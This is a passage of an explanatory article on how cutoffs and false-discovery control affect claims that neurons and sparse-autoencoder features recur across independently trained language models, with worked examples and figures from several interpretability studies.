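# Cutoffs and false discovery control in claims that neural network features are universal

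## What does it mean to call a feature universal?

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks call a component universal when a close counterpart appears in other, independently trained networks. They usually report universality as a percentage, such as the share of a language model's neurons that recur in a second copy of the model, or the share of features from one analysis that reappear in the next. To calculate it, they score how similar components are, search thousands of candidates for each component's best match, and count the pairs that score above a cutoff.

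### Neurons, features and seeds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A neuron is a component of a layer that outputs a single number, its activation, for each token. Some neurons respond to one thing that is easy to describe. For example, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*) found a neuron in retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Other neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons are hard to compare across models because a neuron in another model might share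 only one of their meanings.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to untangle them. It takes the activation vector $h$ of one layer at one token and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions, few of them active at once:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than $h$, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero while keeping the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space. That direction, together with its activation $z_i$ on each input, is a feature. (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, also requires that a feature causally affect how the model expresses some concept.) "Unit" means either a neuron or an SAE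 feature.

A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from, so runs with different seeds are independent repeats of the same experiment. Studies can vary the seed of the language model or of the SAE. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and varied only the SAE's seed. If a feature fails to recur in their setting, that is evidence about the SAE's training, but not necessarily about the language model.

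The universality hypothesis is older than most of these tools. Olah and colleagues stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" and called it speculative. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out some computation. Much of research strategy depends on whether the hypothesis is true. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up the features of each new model in it. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

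Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may use different internal representations, from strong universality, in which the representations also converge. Their survey finds less support for the strong form. Counting matched units tests the even narrower claim that individual components in different models specialise in the same work, which Gurnee and colleagues call implementation universality. A low count is compatible with weak universality, because two networks can hold the same information but divide it among their units differently.

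### The first counts

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did the early work on matching units by correlation in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies were all between 58.65 and 58.84 percent, so it was natural to ask whether they had learned the same things. To find out, they ran the same validation images through all four networks, correlated each unit with every unit in the same layer of another network, and looked for its highest correlation.

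Some first-layer units in one network correlated almost perfectly with units in the other, but 17 percent of the layer's units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share without a counterpart rose to 37 percent in the second layer, 63 percent in the third and 92 percent in the fourth, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth.

Li and colleagues also tried predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of several units in the other, rather than from a single counterpart. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units predicted a unit fairly well, so some features that had seemed missing because no single unit matched them were spread over a handful of units. In the third to fifth layers the predictions were poor, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations differed or the fitting had failed.

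### The matching pipeline

Work on language models has kept the same skeleton. Researchers feed the same text to models A and B and record every unit's activation at every token. They compute a match score $s(i,j)$ for each unit $i$ of A and each unit $j$ of B, and for each $i$ they keep the candidate with the highest score, its best match. They declare the unit matched if that score reaches a cutoff $\tau$. The result they report is the universal fraction, the share of A's $m$ tested units that pass:

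$$s_i=\max_j s(i,j),\qquad \text{universal fraction}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]$$

The medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of copies yields nearly ten billion correlations, and Gurnee and colleagues computed each one over 100 million tokens. They took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer. They averaged this difference over the four other copies and called the result excess correlation. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3 percent) had an excess correlation above 0.5. Across all the models they tried, the share ranged from 1 to 5 percent.

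The usual score is the Pearson correlation of activations. With $a_{it}$ for the activation of unit $i$ at token $t$, $b_{jt}$ for that of candidate $j$, bars for averages over the $n$ tokens and $\sigma$ for standard deviations,

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(a_{it}-\bar a_i)(b_{jt}-\bar b_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale, so a unit that always fires twice as strongly as another still correlates with it perfectly.

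In an invented example of the steps, unit U in model A responds to names of weekdays. Model B has only three units. P responds to names of weekdays and a little to the word before them, Q responds to "on", and R responds to capital letters. The text is one sentence of eight tokens.

| Unit | She | left | on | Monday | and | returned | on | Friday | Correlation with U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
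| U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.33 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.82 |

All four units average 1. U deviates from its mean by −1 at six tokens and by 3 at two, so its squared deviations sum to 24. P's sum to 12. The products of their paired deviations sum to 16, so the correlation between U and P is $16/\sqrt{24\times 12}\approx 0.94$. P is the best match, and U counts as universal at a cutoff of 0.9 but not at 0.95.

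If P were deleted from model B, U's best match would be R, at 0.82. U would still pass a cutoff of 0.7, even though a detector of capital letters is not a detector of weekdays. The two would match less closely on a longer text with more names and places.

The pipeline always produces a best match, however poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be the chosen counterpart under two separate matchings and still fall below any fixed similarity cutoff. The paper also shows that the share of matched features can depend heavily on the amount of training data. Measured against an SAE trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, the share of strictly matched features was 2 percent for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 29 percent for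 one trained on 50 million.

The rule above lets several units of A match the same unit of B, whereas a one-to-one assignment gives every unit its own partner. The total score without the one-to-one restriction is always at least as high, so *SharedSAE* (2026) treats unrestricted best-match correlations as an upper bound on what any one-to-one assignment could reach. The difference seems to be small for SAEs trained on the same activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the two rules picked out nearly the same matched features, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets.

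### Comparing directions

Many SAE studies skip the activations and compare the learned directions themselves, using cosine similarity. For directions $d$ and $e$,

$$\cos(d,e)=\frac{d\cdot e}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This is cheap, since it needs no text at all once training is over. Paulo and Belrose used it on two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart by its encoder and its decoder direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7 on both. Only 42 percent qualified.

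Cosines make sense there because both SAEs describe the same activation space. Two separately trained language models have no common space. Suppose a feature points along (0.6, 0.8) in one model and its counterpart points along (0.8, 0.6) in another. Their cosine is 0.96. If the second model had learned the same layout turned by 90 degrees, the counterpart would point along (−0.6, 0.8) and the cosine would drop to 0.28, even though the same inputs would activate it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in small transformers, the feature directions of two seeds disagree until a rotation aligns the two spaces.

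The cosine between features from two models is often undefined because the models' activation vectors have different numbers of entries. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models whose vectors have 512 and 768 entries, and paired features by activation correlation instead. Correlation requires only that both models see the same inputs and, in practice, that they split text into the same tokens so that the activations line up. They used only models with a common tokenizer.

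Cosine similarity would not work for comparing features across models even if their vectors had the same number of entries. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares a Pythia transformer with Mamba, which has a different architecture. Both models have vectors of 768 entries, but this comparison also uses correlations, computed across a million shared tokens.

### Chance and closeness

A single cutoff is used to decide both whether a match between two units could be due to chance and whether the units are similar enough to count as the same feature. These questions are separate because two units can have a real relation that is still too loose to make them the same feature. Anyone who picks a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.7 takes a position on both questions, usually without saying so.

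The standard statistical way to account for chance starts with a null, a model of how match scores behave when no real correspondence exists. For the weekday unit, a crude null is that a candidate fires with equal strength on two of the eight tokens, picked at random. The p-value is the probability, under the null, of a score at least as high as the one observed. Eight tokens contain 28 possible pairs, so a single candidate, chosen in advance, has a 1/28 chance (about 0.036) of correlating perfectly with U.

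However, the best match is chosen after searching all the candidates, so the null distribution has to include that search. Among 1,000 such candidates, about 36 would fire on exactly Monday and Friday by chance, so a perfect best match is close to certain and its p-value is close to 1.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, warns that a p-value is not the probability that chance produced the data. A p-value of 0.01 for a matched neuron therefore does not mean that the match has a 99 percent chance of being real.

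A false positive is a unit that researchers declare matched even though the null hypothesis is true for it, such as U paired with one of those 36 candidates. The expected number of false positives grows with the number of units tested. If none of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons had a real counterpart and a researcher accepted every p-value up to 0.05, they would expect about 4,900 false matches.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) compares two ways of limiting false positives. Let $R$ be the number of declared matches and $V$ the number of those that are false.

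$$\text{family-wise error rate}=P(V\ge 1),\qquad \text{FDR}=E\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\right],\ \text{with } \frac{V}{R}=0 \text{ when } R=0$$

The family-wise error rate is the probability of declaring even one false match. If a researcher held it at 5 percent and repeated the study many times, at most one in twenty of the resulting catalogues of universal neurons would contain any false matches. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false matches among those declared. At an FDR of 5 percent, a catalogue of 400 neurons would typically contain around 20 false matches.

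When no unit has a real counterpart, every declared match is false, and the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is lower or equal, so limiting it instead usually lets more true matches through. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the FDR in screening, where the aim is to find many candidates without including too many false ones to follow up. The search for universal neurons has a fairly similar aim.

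None of this touches closeness. If tokens were independent, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, which for 100 million tokens is 0.0001. A correlation of 0.01 would then lie a hundred standard errors from zero, far beyond chance, while one unit's activation accounted for a ten-thousandth of the variance in the other's. (Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real margin is smaller.)

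Two features can be highly correlated and still be different. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which would fire together on most photographs of dogs. Even a very small p-value for that correlation would not show that they are the same feature.

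## How are cutoffs such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 chosen, and how much do they matter?

Most matching studies use a cutoff of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A typical pair of unrelated units scores far below all three over long texts and in wide layers, so choosing among them mostly means deciding how similar two units must be to count as a match. Some researchers said they had picked a round number. Others looked for a gap in the distribution of scores, and several later papers have copied the resulting cutoff.

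### What a score of 0.7 means

The square of the cosine between two directions is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. At a cosine of 0.7 that share is 49 percent, so about half of the squared length of a matched feature's direction is perpendicular to its counterpart. The same applies to a Pearson correlation, which is the cosine between two lists of activations after subtracting their means. If two neurons correlate at 0.7, a linear prediction of one neuron's activations from the other's leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

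Two features that both match a third at this level need not match each other either. Suppose feature B has a cosine of $c$ with both A and C. If the parts of A and C that point away from B are orthogonal, the cosine between A and C is $c^2$. In the worst case those parts point in opposite directions, and the cosine is $2c^2-1$.

| Cosine with B | Angle | Squared length in common | A with C, other parts unrelated | A with C, worst case |
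|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 0.81 | 0.62 |

At a cutoff of 0.7, two features can each match a third and still stand at right angles to each other.

### 0.5, a round number

For neurons, the usual cutoff is an excess correlation of 0.5. Written as a formula, the measure that Gurnee and colleagues introduced is

$$\text{excess}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_{ik}-r^{\text{mix}}_{ik}\right)$$

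Here $K$ is the number of other models, $r_{ik}$ is neuron $i$'s best correlation with a real neuron of model $k$, and $r^{\text{mix}}_{ik}$ is its best correlation after the random rotation. The rotation multiplies a layer's activations by a random matrix, which makes each element of the result a random mixture of the layer's real neurons. The mixtures carry roughly the same information as the layer, but training has not pushed any of them to specialise. If neuron $i$ correlates as well with the best mixture as with the best real neuron, its excess is near zero and the match is unremarkable.

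Because the excess subtracts a neuron's best correlation with a mixture, a cutoff of 0.5 on the excess is stricter than a cutoff of 0.5 on the correlation itself. For example, a hypothetical neuron has best correlations of 0.72, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.65 in four other models, and its best correlation with a mixture is 0.20 each time. Its average correlation is 0.70, so its excess is 0.50. If its best correlation with a mixture were 0.35 each time, it would need an average of 0.85 to pass.

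The averaging also lets a neuron pass when one model lacks it, since correlations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 also average 0.70. This seems rare in practice. Among the neurons that passed in GPT-2 medium, a neuron's best correlation in each of the other models varied by an average of 0.105 from the highest to the lowest.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote that there is "no principled threshold at which a neuron should be deemed universal", and they did not argue for their cutoff of 0.5. The 1,253 neurons that passed it in GPT-2 medium are 1.27 percent of the total, although they reported 1.23 percent. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small, which they found surprising. About 1,530 of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons passed, more than in GPT-2 medium, which is a larger model.

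The neurons above the 0.5 cutoff are unusual. They have large weights and are inactive on most tokens but occasionally activate very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single thing. The inputs to the other neurons mostly follow a bell curve. This is good evidence that excess correlation reflects a real difference between neurons. It does not show that 0.5 is a better cutoff than 0.4, which would require looking separately at the neurons with excess correlations between those two values.

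Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) varied the cutoff in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. They took five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training and computed each neuron's excess correlation with one other copy at a time. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed each cutoff, averaged across models.

| Training steps | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
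| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

At 300,000 steps, the model has about 4,180, 2,110 or 890 universal neurons, depending on which of three reasonable-looking cutoffs is used. If the count falls smoothly between these cutoffs, raising the cutoff by 0.01 removes 7 to 9 percent of the neurons that passed.

The choice of cutoff affects the universal fraction much more than it affects that fraction's relative growth during training. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, the fraction grew by 18 to 21 percent of its starting value at every cutoff. Nandan and colleagues can therefore fairly say that universal neurons become more common during training, whichever cutoff is right, but the claim that 5.71 percent of neurons are universal depends on the cutoff.

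Even with the same cutoff of 0.5, Gurnee and colleagues count 4.16 percent of neurons in GPT-2 small as universal, while Nandan and colleagues count 5.71 percent. Nandan and colleagues' smaller sample of text, 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, may contribute to the difference. Averaging across copies of the model probably matters more. A neuron with an excess of 0.8 in one other copy and 0.3 in three averages 0.425, so it fails under the original definition, but it passes in one of the four separate comparisons.

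### 0.7, a valley between two peaks

Paulo and Belrose chose a cutoff of 0.7 because it separates two clumps they saw when they plotted the cosines of paired features for Pythia-160M. They had paired the features of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. In the high clump, the two features in a pair tended to fire in similar contexts. The low clump contained features they called orphans, which the algorithm had paired with more or less unrelated features because every feature must get a partner. The cosines were usually low when the encoder and decoder pairings gave a feature different partners.

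Paulo and Belrose then used an automated method to describe the features in words. In a pair with an alignment of 0.97, both features respond to adverbs of frequency, such as "often". A pair at 0.75 responds to percent signs in both SAEs. In a pair at 0.44, one feature responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. These examples illustrate the 0.7 cutoff but can't test it, because Paulo and Belrose looked for pairs above it in which both descriptions were accurate and pairs below it in which only one was.

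The rule that gave a shared fraction of 42 percent for Pythia-160M gave 30 percent for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour instead of using the Hungarian algorithm barely changed the shared fraction.

The valley matters because of how a fraction above a cutoff behaves. Let $f(s)$ be the density of units at score $s$. The universal fraction at cutoff $\tau$ is the area under $f$ to the right of $\tau$, so a small shift $\delta$ changes it by

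$$U(\tau)-U(\tau+\delta)\approx f(\tau)\,\delta$$

When the cutoff $\tau$ lies in a valley of the score distribution, $f(\tau)$ is small and few units score close to the cutoff. Small changes in the cutoff or noise in the scores therefore barely change the fraction of units above it. On a slope, many units score close to the cutoff, so the fraction is sensitive to both. A valley means that the data contain two groups and that the cutoff falls between them, but it does not prove that the pairs above the cutoff are the same feature.

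Later papers reused the 0.7 cutoff, sometimes for data with a different shape. Ghosh and colleagues adopted it from Paulo and Belrose as a "strict" criterion in their study of how much data an SAE needs. They also reported results at 0.3 and 0.5 for two of their models, Pythia-160M and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. To keep activations sparse, their ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on total activation, while their BatchTopK SAEs keep only the strongest activations in each batch and set the rest to zero. The table shows the percentage of features shared with the reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million tokens.

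| Model and SAE type | Training tokens | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 5 million | 33.1 | 22.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 50 million | 61.7 | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 5 million | 34.2 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 50 million | 72.8 | 49.5 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 5 million | 47.8 | 29.8 | 23.5 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 50 million | 65.9 | 42.5 | 32.2 |
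| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 5 million | 31.8 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 50 million | 61.6 | 38.1 | 14.9 |

Subtracting neighbouring columns gives a rough picture of the distribution of scores. A feature must pass on both its encoder and its decoder cosine, so its score here is the lower of the two. For the ReLU SAE trained on Qwen with 50 million tokens, each 0.1 of score contains about 10 percent of the features between 0.3 and 0.5, 6 percent between 0.5 and 0.7, and 10 percent above 0.7. This distribution has a valley in about the same place as the one Paulo and Belrose found. For the BatchTopK SAE trained on the same number of tokens, the figures are 12, 16 and 6 percent, so the distribution peaks between 0.5 and 0.7, and the cutoff of 0.7 is above that peak.

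The choice of cutoff can change which type of SAE appears to give more reproducible features. On Qwen with 50 million tokens, BatchTopK is ahead at 0.3 and 0.5, but ReLU is well ahead at 0.7, so a researcher who tested only Qwen could reach either conclusion without making a mistake. On Pythia, ReLU leads at every cutoff, by 4 percentage points at 0.3 and by 17 at 0.7.

The apparent benefit of more data also depends on the cutoff. Going from 5 to 50 million tokens multiplies the shared fraction of the Qwen BatchTopK SAE by 16 at a cutoff of 0.7, by 7 at 0.5 and by 2 at 0.3. More data helps at all three cutoffs, but the 16-fold increase suggests that the SAE trained on 5 million tokens had found almost none of the features, when many of them already had loosely aligned counterparts. In the Gemma-2-2B SAE, only 2 percent of features were strictly matched, but the encoder and decoder pairings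 agreed on the counterpart for 67 percent of features, and the average decoder cosine was 0.454.

Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pair with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6 in which one feature responds to medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. This single example shows that such mismatched pairs can have alignments around 0.5, though not how common they are.

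Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also used 0.7 as their main cutoff. They studied pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, and trained SAEs on three small language models before and after pruning. Their method covers cutoffs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but they report match rates only for 0.7, so the paper doesn't show how quickly the rates fall as the cutoff rises.

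They did report one result at several cutoffs. They fitted a simple statistical model that predicts whether a feature will survive pruning (still have a match afterwards) from how often it fires and how much of the language model they removed. The predictions were right for 76.8 percent of features at a cutoff of 0.6, 69.5 percent at 0.7 and 83.2 percent at 0.8. Accuracy depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. If hardly any feature survives at a strict cutoff, predicting that none will is usually correct. The probability that the statistical model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor doesn't have this problem, and it was 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81 at the three cutoffs. As with the growth of universal neurons during training, the relationship between the variables changed less across cutoffs than any count did.

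A researcher could fit the cutoff to an outcome rather than choose it from the scores alone. One such outcome is how a language model's output changes when the researcher removes a matched feature.

### 0.9, for strict recovery

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, used a cutoff of 0.9 and gave no reason for it. They trained a six-layer transformer on drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, then trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features on each layer. They called a feature of a smaller SAE strictly recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one feature of a larger SAE exceeded 0.9.

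The recovered share ranged from 22.7 to 82.0 percent, depending on the layer and the sizes. Varadi and colleagues also report the average cosine next to each share, which gives some information about the features that failed. For the step from 2,048 to 4,096 features, the first and fifth layers have similar shares under the strict criterion, 46.3 and 45.1 percent, but their average cosines are 0.623 and 0.861.

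Every recovered feature has a cosine between 0.9 and 1, so the unrecovered features must average between 0.30 and 0.38 in the first layer and between 0.75 and 0.83 in the fifth. The first layer probably has two groups of features, with the cutoff somewhere above the gap between them. In the fifth layer, a large share of the features fall just below the cutoff. Lowering it to 0.7 would raise the share recovered there by at least 12 percentage points, and probably far more, and the two layers would no longer look alike.

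Varadi and colleagues noticed the same divergence in the deeper layers and suggested that it might come from feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a large SAE replace one broad feature in a small one. They did not test this. If they are right, features are counted as lost at a cutoff of 0.9 even though the larger SAE still represents their content as several narrower features.

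### The same cutoff on a different score

A cutoff of 0.7 on decoder directions is a different test from a cutoff of 0.7 on activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues applied both to the same SAEs in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026). They trained five 64-feature SAEs with different seeds on one layer of TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories, and compared all ten pairs. By decoder direction, 1.09 percent of features had a counterpart at 0.7 or above, which is less than one feature per pair of SAEs. By activation, 28.7 percent did on stories about families and 30.9 percent did on stories about animals.

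Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two scores can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. Two features can have the same direction but never fire on the same input, for instance when an SAE has split one concept into two cases. Their cosine is then 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Two features can also always fire together, in fixed proportion, while pointing at right angles to each other.

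Part of the gap in the experiment comes from the definition of the activation score. Suvorikova and colleagues did not subtract the means, as a Pearson correlation does. For activations $h_j$ and $h_k$ their score is

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)=\frac{E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

Suppose two features are independent, and each equals 1 on a share $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest. Then $E[h_jh_k]=p^2$ and $E[h_j^2]=E[h_k^2]=p$, so the score is $p$, while the Pearson correlation is 0. In these SAEs, 16 of the 64 features are active at a time, so two unrelated features would typically score about 0.25. In an SAE with 32 of 6,144 features active, they would score about 0.005, so the same cutoff is easier to reach in a small, dense SAE. When Suvorikova and colleagues matched the features one to one on the family stories, the average score was 0.57 without subtracting the means and 0.48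 with Pearson correlation.

The shared fraction by activation also depends on the text. With the same SAEs, it was 2.2 percentage points lower on the family stories than on the animal stories, a difference well outside the sampling error. Decoder directions do not depend on the text, so the 1.09 percent is the same for both.

### Dimensions and dictionary sizes

Even when similarity is always measured by cosine, a cutoff of 0.7 is stricter relative to chance in models with more dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. In TinyStories-1M, which has 64 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.125, so 0.7 is 5.6 standard deviations above zero. It is 19 standard deviations above zero in Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, and 45 in Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096.

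A cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable in 64 dimensions, where it is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, but in 4,096 dimensions it is 19 standard deviations from zero, and two features that score 0.3 are almost certainly related. These figures are only a guide, because real feature directions are not spread evenly over the space. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 therefore excludes more real but loose relationships in a large model than in a small one. This may be right if the aim is to find near-copies, but it means that the 42 percent in Pythia and the 30 percent in Llama are not measured on a common scale.

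The number of features in the SAE has two opposite effects. With more candidates, even an arbitrary direction has a slightly closer best match. In the molecular study, the average best cosine for random directions was about 0.15 with 4,096 candidates and 0.16 with 8,192, a small difference given how far both values are from the cutoff. The second effect is larger. Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds had a smaller share of features in common when their SAEs had more features. Allowing more features to be active at once also lowered the share, while longer training raised it. They add that earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, had found more than 90 percent of features shared between seeds.

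### Runs that start from the same weights

Borobia and colleagues found that when both SAEs were trained on the same model, only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matched between seeds at a cutoff of 0.7. They also required each feature to be the other's nearest neighbour. These rates are far below the 42 and 30 percent of Paulo and Belrose. One likely reason is that their SAEs were trained on only 1.5 million distinct tokens, repeated many times, while the Pythia SAEs were trained on 8 billion.

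The match rate between the original model and its lightly pruned versions, 50 to 80 percent of features, is harder to explain. Borobia and colleagues argue that it must reflect the effects of pruning, not the randomness of SAE training, because it is 18 to 29 times the rate between seeds. But a pruned model cannot plausibly resemble the original more than the original resembles itself. They used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons across conditions, so the two SAEs in each pair most likely started from the same random weights and stayed fairly close during training.

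The same explanation might account for the paper's most striking result, that features which rarely fire survive pruning best. In one of the Gemma models, with 30 percent of the weights removed, 76.0 percent of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6 percent of the most frequent fifth. Training adjusts a feature mainly when it fires, so a rare feature would stay close to its starting direction in both runs. If the starting directions were identical, it would match for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison with one seed before pruning and a different seed after would show whether this explanation is right.

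Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about earlier work that matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had told them that every SAE in the collection used for that work had the same seed. The data-budget study by Ghosh and colleagues may also be affected. In two of the three example pairs it prints, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely among 16,000 or more features if the runs had started from different weights. If the runs started from the same weights, the study's percentages would overestimate what an independent run would recover.

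### Shares of what?

Studies also calculate the universal fraction from different numbers of features. In an SAE with 15 features, 14 matches give a match rate of 93.3 percent, and one match more or less changes the rate by 6.7 points. The Pythia SAE of Paulo and Belrose has a lower match rate, 42 percent, but it has 32,768 features, so about 13,800 of them match, nearly a thousand times as many as in the smaller SAE.

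Large SAEs often contain dead features, which never fire on the test text. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 2,000 are dead and 3,000 of the live ones match at a given cutoff. The universal fraction is 30 percent of all features or 37.5 percent of live ones. If 1,400 of the matches are among the 2,000 most active features, a study that tests only those at the same cutoff will report 70 percent.

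The effect of restricting the test to active features is hard to predict. When Paulo and Belrose compared one SAE with eight others, the features that fired most often recurred in all eight and those that fired least often recurred in none, but many features with no counterpart fired more often than features that recurred in all eight. In the pruning study, testing only the most active features would drastically lower the match rate.

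Some studies weight the features instead of dropping any. Suvorikova and colleagues weighted each feature by its energy, which is its mean squared activation, and measured the total mismatch between SAEs trained with different seeds. In three small language models, the features that carried half of the energy contributed only 16 to 29 percent of the mismatch, while the weakest features, which carried a tenth of the energy, contributed 28 to 40 percent. Two SAEs can therefore agree on most of what they use to reconstruct the model's activations and still disagree on most of their features when every feature counts equally.

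When the two SAEs differ in size, the share of features that match also depends on which SAE's total it is divided by. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in their 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE. They propose that an SAE of limited size learns the most common features in its data first and that larger SAEs keep these while adding rarer ones.

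This result is compatible with the finding that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features, because the two studies used different denominators. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs of equal size, so their denominator grew with every rare feature that the larger SAEs added. Peng and colleagues always divided by the number of features in the small SAE. Seventy percent of its 4,096 features is about 2,870. If each of those matched a different feature in the largest SAE, the matches would make up 2.2 percent of that SAE.

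## How many matches would pass a cutoff by chance?

Chance matches accumulate in two ways in a universality study. Researchers compare each unit with every candidate in the other model and keep the best score, so one high score by chance is enough to make a unit look matched. They also test every unit in the first model, so even if a chance match is rare for any one unit, many can occur across all of them.

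### Many candidates, many units

Suppose an unrelated candidate passes the cutoff with probability $p$, and fails with probability $1-p$. If the candidates' scores are independent, all $M$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^M$, so

$$P(\text{a unit finds a false match})=1-(1-p)^M$$

With $N$ tested units, none of which has a real counterpart, the expected number of falsely matched units is $N$ times this probability.

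In GPT-2 medium, $M$ and $N$ are both 98,304. A $p$ of 0.00001 would be strong evidence for a single pair chosen in advance. But at that $p$, $(1-p)^M$ is about 0.37, so 63 percent of units, or about 61,500, have at least one false match. If researchers searched only the 4,096 neurons of one layer for each unit, 4 percent of units, or about 3,900, would have a false match.

Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, derive the same formula for a search within one set of variables, where each variable has all the others as candidates. They had in mind data such as gene expression, where there can also be billions of correlations.

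### A cutoff for 9.66 billion comparisons

To find out which correlation corresponds to a given $p$, researchers need a null for correlations. The standard one uses a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, set out, if two unrelated variables have $n$ independent observations, then approximately

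$$\sqrt{n-3}\;\operatorname{artanh}(r)\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

A cutoff that lies $z$ standard deviations above zero on this scale is therefore a correlation of $r=\tanh(z/\sqrt{n-3})$.

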